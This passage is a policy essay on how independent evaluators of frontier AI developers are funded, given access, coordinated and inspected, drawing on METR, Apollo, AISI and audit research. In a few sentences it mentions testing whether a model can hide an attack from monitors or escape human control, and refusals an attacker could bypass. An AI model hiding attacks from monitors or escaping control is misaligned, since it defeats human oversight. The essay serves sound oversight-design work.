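Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because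 a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September that independent evaluators would have employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded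 work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilots may still produce useful evidence. Von Arx's point about conversations matters most for coherence, because an employee can tell an assessor about a system that is outside every evaluator's scope.

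Embedded assessors also differ in whether the company they assess pays them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting company, would evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment. Disagreements between a paid and an unpaid assessor at the same company would be informative, but only if both could publish.

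Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot check Anthropic at all because it is too closely tied to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared centre that also hosts some of them. Its finances look stronger, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. That money can pay for more staff, but it can't stop a developer from ending a voluntary arrangement. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its October terms, which removed the veto but did not prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

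In the audit research, years with a client seemed to help and visits did not, which suggests that the benefit of embedding will come more from familiarity than from presence. Six weeks may be too short to gain much of that benefit. But long service can also make an assessor reluctant to criticise colleagues, which is one reason to require a cooling-off period before anyone moves between an evaluator and a developer, as OpenAI's programme does.

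### One evaluator across four companies

An evaluator that applies the same questions to several developers can make their answers easier to compare. METR tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering the month from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.
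2. Each also supplied private information about the models' abilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies approved which private facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote one public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment but had no right to approve it.

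METR assessed companies instead of single models and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, independent of product launches. Assessing the whole company helps avoid overlooking its riskiest model, which may be one the public never sees. The regular schedule also gives evaluators more than the few days they usually get before a release.

A participating company could leave without any announcement until it had approved the use of any private information. Four companies finished, but readers can't tell whether others started and left. If the companies with the worst evidence are the most likely to leave, a report on the rest will look too favourable. In a financial audit, by contrast, a lead auditor whose client blocks the work must withdraw or decline to give an opinion, and investors can treat the missing opinion as a warning.

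METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected both the exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves more trust for disclosing these choices than it would for hiding them. But the exercise lost some of the comparison that makes a single evaluator valuable. The next round, tentatively planned for late 2026, would be more informative if participants agreed at the start that METR could name anyone who left.

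### A government body that tests or buys tests

A government body can pay evaluators without taking a developer's money, and it can handle secrets that private evaluators may not see. It can test models itself, as AISI does, or use outside specialists. METR works with AISI and provides technical assistance to the EU's AI Office.

A body buying tests could divide the contract into lots, perhaps for biology, hacking and loss of control. Separate lots would let small specialists bid for the work they do best and stop one supplier from setting every method. But they would also recreate the gaps the buyer wanted to close. For example, a bidder for the hacking lot has no reason to study whether a model can hide an attack from monitors if that question belongs to the loss-of-control lot. The buyer could fund a further lot for combinations of risks, require every supplier to keep the same records,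 and name the official who must judge the results as a whole. It would also need a way to add work after signing, because new models may bring risks missing from the tender.

Public funding does not guarantee access to a developer's information. After METR published its estimate of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the report's redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information, which she called commercially sensitive and potentially useful to other developers. She accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Funding alone would not have changed her answer, though another government body might get more information through a private agreement or a legal power.

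*Frontier AI Auditing* favors private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do everything themselves. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is targeting 15 December for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators. A developer's proposal for its own oversight will need outside scrutiny, but it could settle whether public funding carries any right to see evidence.

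### The case against central coordination

Evaluators may lose their independence from each other when one organisation plans everything. A lead that hires the specialists, writes their instructions and edits their findings has much the same power over them as a developer. If a lead with a deadline had been in charge when Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 formally, it might have replaced Apollo with a more compliant firm. A lead might also have left AISI's own test of GPT-6 Astra out of the plan.

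Central planning can also spread one method's errors to every evaluator, because evaluators who share a harness all miss the abilities it fails to reveal. If three evaluators instead use harnesses with unrelated faults, and each harness misses 10% of a model's dangerous abilities, all three will miss a given ability only once in a thousand cases. Real harnesses probably share some faults, so variety would help less than this, but requiring everyone to use one harness removes the benefit completely.

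This objection is especially strong while evaluation methods are immature. Cotra warns that it may be too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that anyone could cleanly check. If a lead evaluator chose one alignment test for everyone in 2026, it might make that test's weaknesses permanent. Financial auditors can follow a common plan more safely because they largely agree on what counts as revenue.

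With a single coordinator, a developer that wants a gentler report has only one organisation to win over. METR's account of its pilot shows how the need for good relations can influence even a careful evaluator. Attackers also have a reason to target the coordinator, because it may hold several developers' secrets. In 2026 thieves stole a key that METR used for public models, and attackers later probed its public systems. METR believes that neither group reached sensitive information, but a breach of an evaluator that held every developer's unredacted reports could do much more damage.

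Finally, coordination takes time that evaluators often don't have. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. If a lead had spent two of them agreeing on instructions and two more reviewing the results, only four would have been left for testing. Late work was the most common complaint about badly coordinated audits.

### Shared records and separate methods

These objections are mostly about control over methods. But many failures in divided testing come from missing information. Nobody knew that a test covered an old version, that two evaluators counted successes differently, or that a combination of risks was going untested. Evaluators can fix much of this without agreeing on how to test.

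| What evaluators share | What each evaluator decides alone |
|---|---|
| A list of risks, with a tester's name or a blank beside each | The tasks and the attacks |
| The exact model version and its safeguards | The harness and the elicitation |
| Definitions of an attempt, a success and cheating | Whether to report a second result under its own definition |
| Scores, budgets and logs, with dangerous details held back | What the evidence shows |
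| Notice of any error found later | Whether to publish, and in what words |

In this design, someone keeps the shared register and asks about missing or contradictory entries but cannot change a finding. Evaluators write down their own conclusions before reading anyone else's, so that an early result does not sway the others. They then exchange records and try to explain any differences. Each keeps the right to publish a dissent.

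If evaluators keep separate harnesses, one may catch what another misses. A developer that wants to suppress a finding would have to persuade several organisations, and the register would show that a test had taken place. Most of the preparation can happen before anyone gets access to the model, because the list of risks and the definitions don't depend on the final version. To limit what a thief could take, each evaluator could keep its own logs, and the register could list only where they are and who may ask for them.

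Evaluators who share records still need to keep some details secret. AISI summarises a Canadian institute's argument for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold dangerous biological or hacking data and details of jailbreaks. Withholding them prevents misuse and keeps test answers out of future models' training data. An evaluator could still disclose that it ran 400 attempts with a budget of 10 million tokens each without revealing the tasks.

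Shared definitions can also cause errors. If everyone agreed to count a refusal as a failed attempt, every evaluator would underestimate a model whose refusals an attacker could bypass. Evaluators therefore need freedom to report a second figure. Even good definitions won't settle every case, as the government institutes found when they labelled agents' behaviour in their third exercise.

The register also doesn't provide a judgement about the whole model, even when its records are complete. One organisation, whether a lead evaluator or a government body, would have to take responsibility for that judgement or state publicly that nobody had made it. It could take sole responsibility, as international audit rules require, without prescribing which harness each evaluator uses. It would need the right to ask questions, read logs and commission an extra test, and it would have to withhold its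 conclusion if the evidence was too weak.

Audit research supports this design only indirectly. It suggests that experienced teams and free communication matter, and that reminding people of their duty can lead them to plan more tests. Nobody has compared separate methods under a shared register with a centrally planned assessment. Researchers could do this by giving a model with planted problems to two sets of evaluators, one using each approach, and counting how many problems each set found, including those that appear only when two abilities combine.

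### Inspecting the evaluators

Under any of these arrangements, outsiders still can't tell whether an evaluator did its work well. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method, so a report may be thin because the developer restricted access, because the evaluator was weak, or both. An inspectorate with access to the records could tell which.

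*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit whose standards need final government approval, and it could punish poor auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. A separate programme would accredit auditors at several levels and in specific specialities, so a firm could qualify to test hacking capabilities without expertise in virology.

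An inspectorate could do several things that no evaluator can do for itself. It could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment and, without publishing it, report whether METR's reasoning was sound. It could check whether a lead evaluator had examined its subcontractors' work. It could plant known problems in test records and measure how many each evaluator missed. If it chose some inspections at random, it could also estimate quality across the field, which the PCAOB could not do from its risk-based inspections.

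In auditing, the work of foreign component auditors showed some signs of improvement after PCAOB inspectors criticised it, but investors hardly reacted to public forms that listed component auditors with known deficiencies. An AI inspectorate might have as little effect if it only published its findings, so it would probably also need the power to bar an evaluator from certain work.

An inspectorate would also face the shortage of settled methods that worries Cotra. Inspectors can't fairly mark down an alignment test for its method when no standard exists, and setting a standard too early would bring back the shared errors that separate methods are meant to avoid. The inspectorate could start by checking things that don't depend on the science: whether the evaluator tested the version it named, kept its logs, counted its results correctly, disclosed its payments and reported what the developer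 refused to show. It would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the developers and evaluators, and its staff would need cooling-off periods too.
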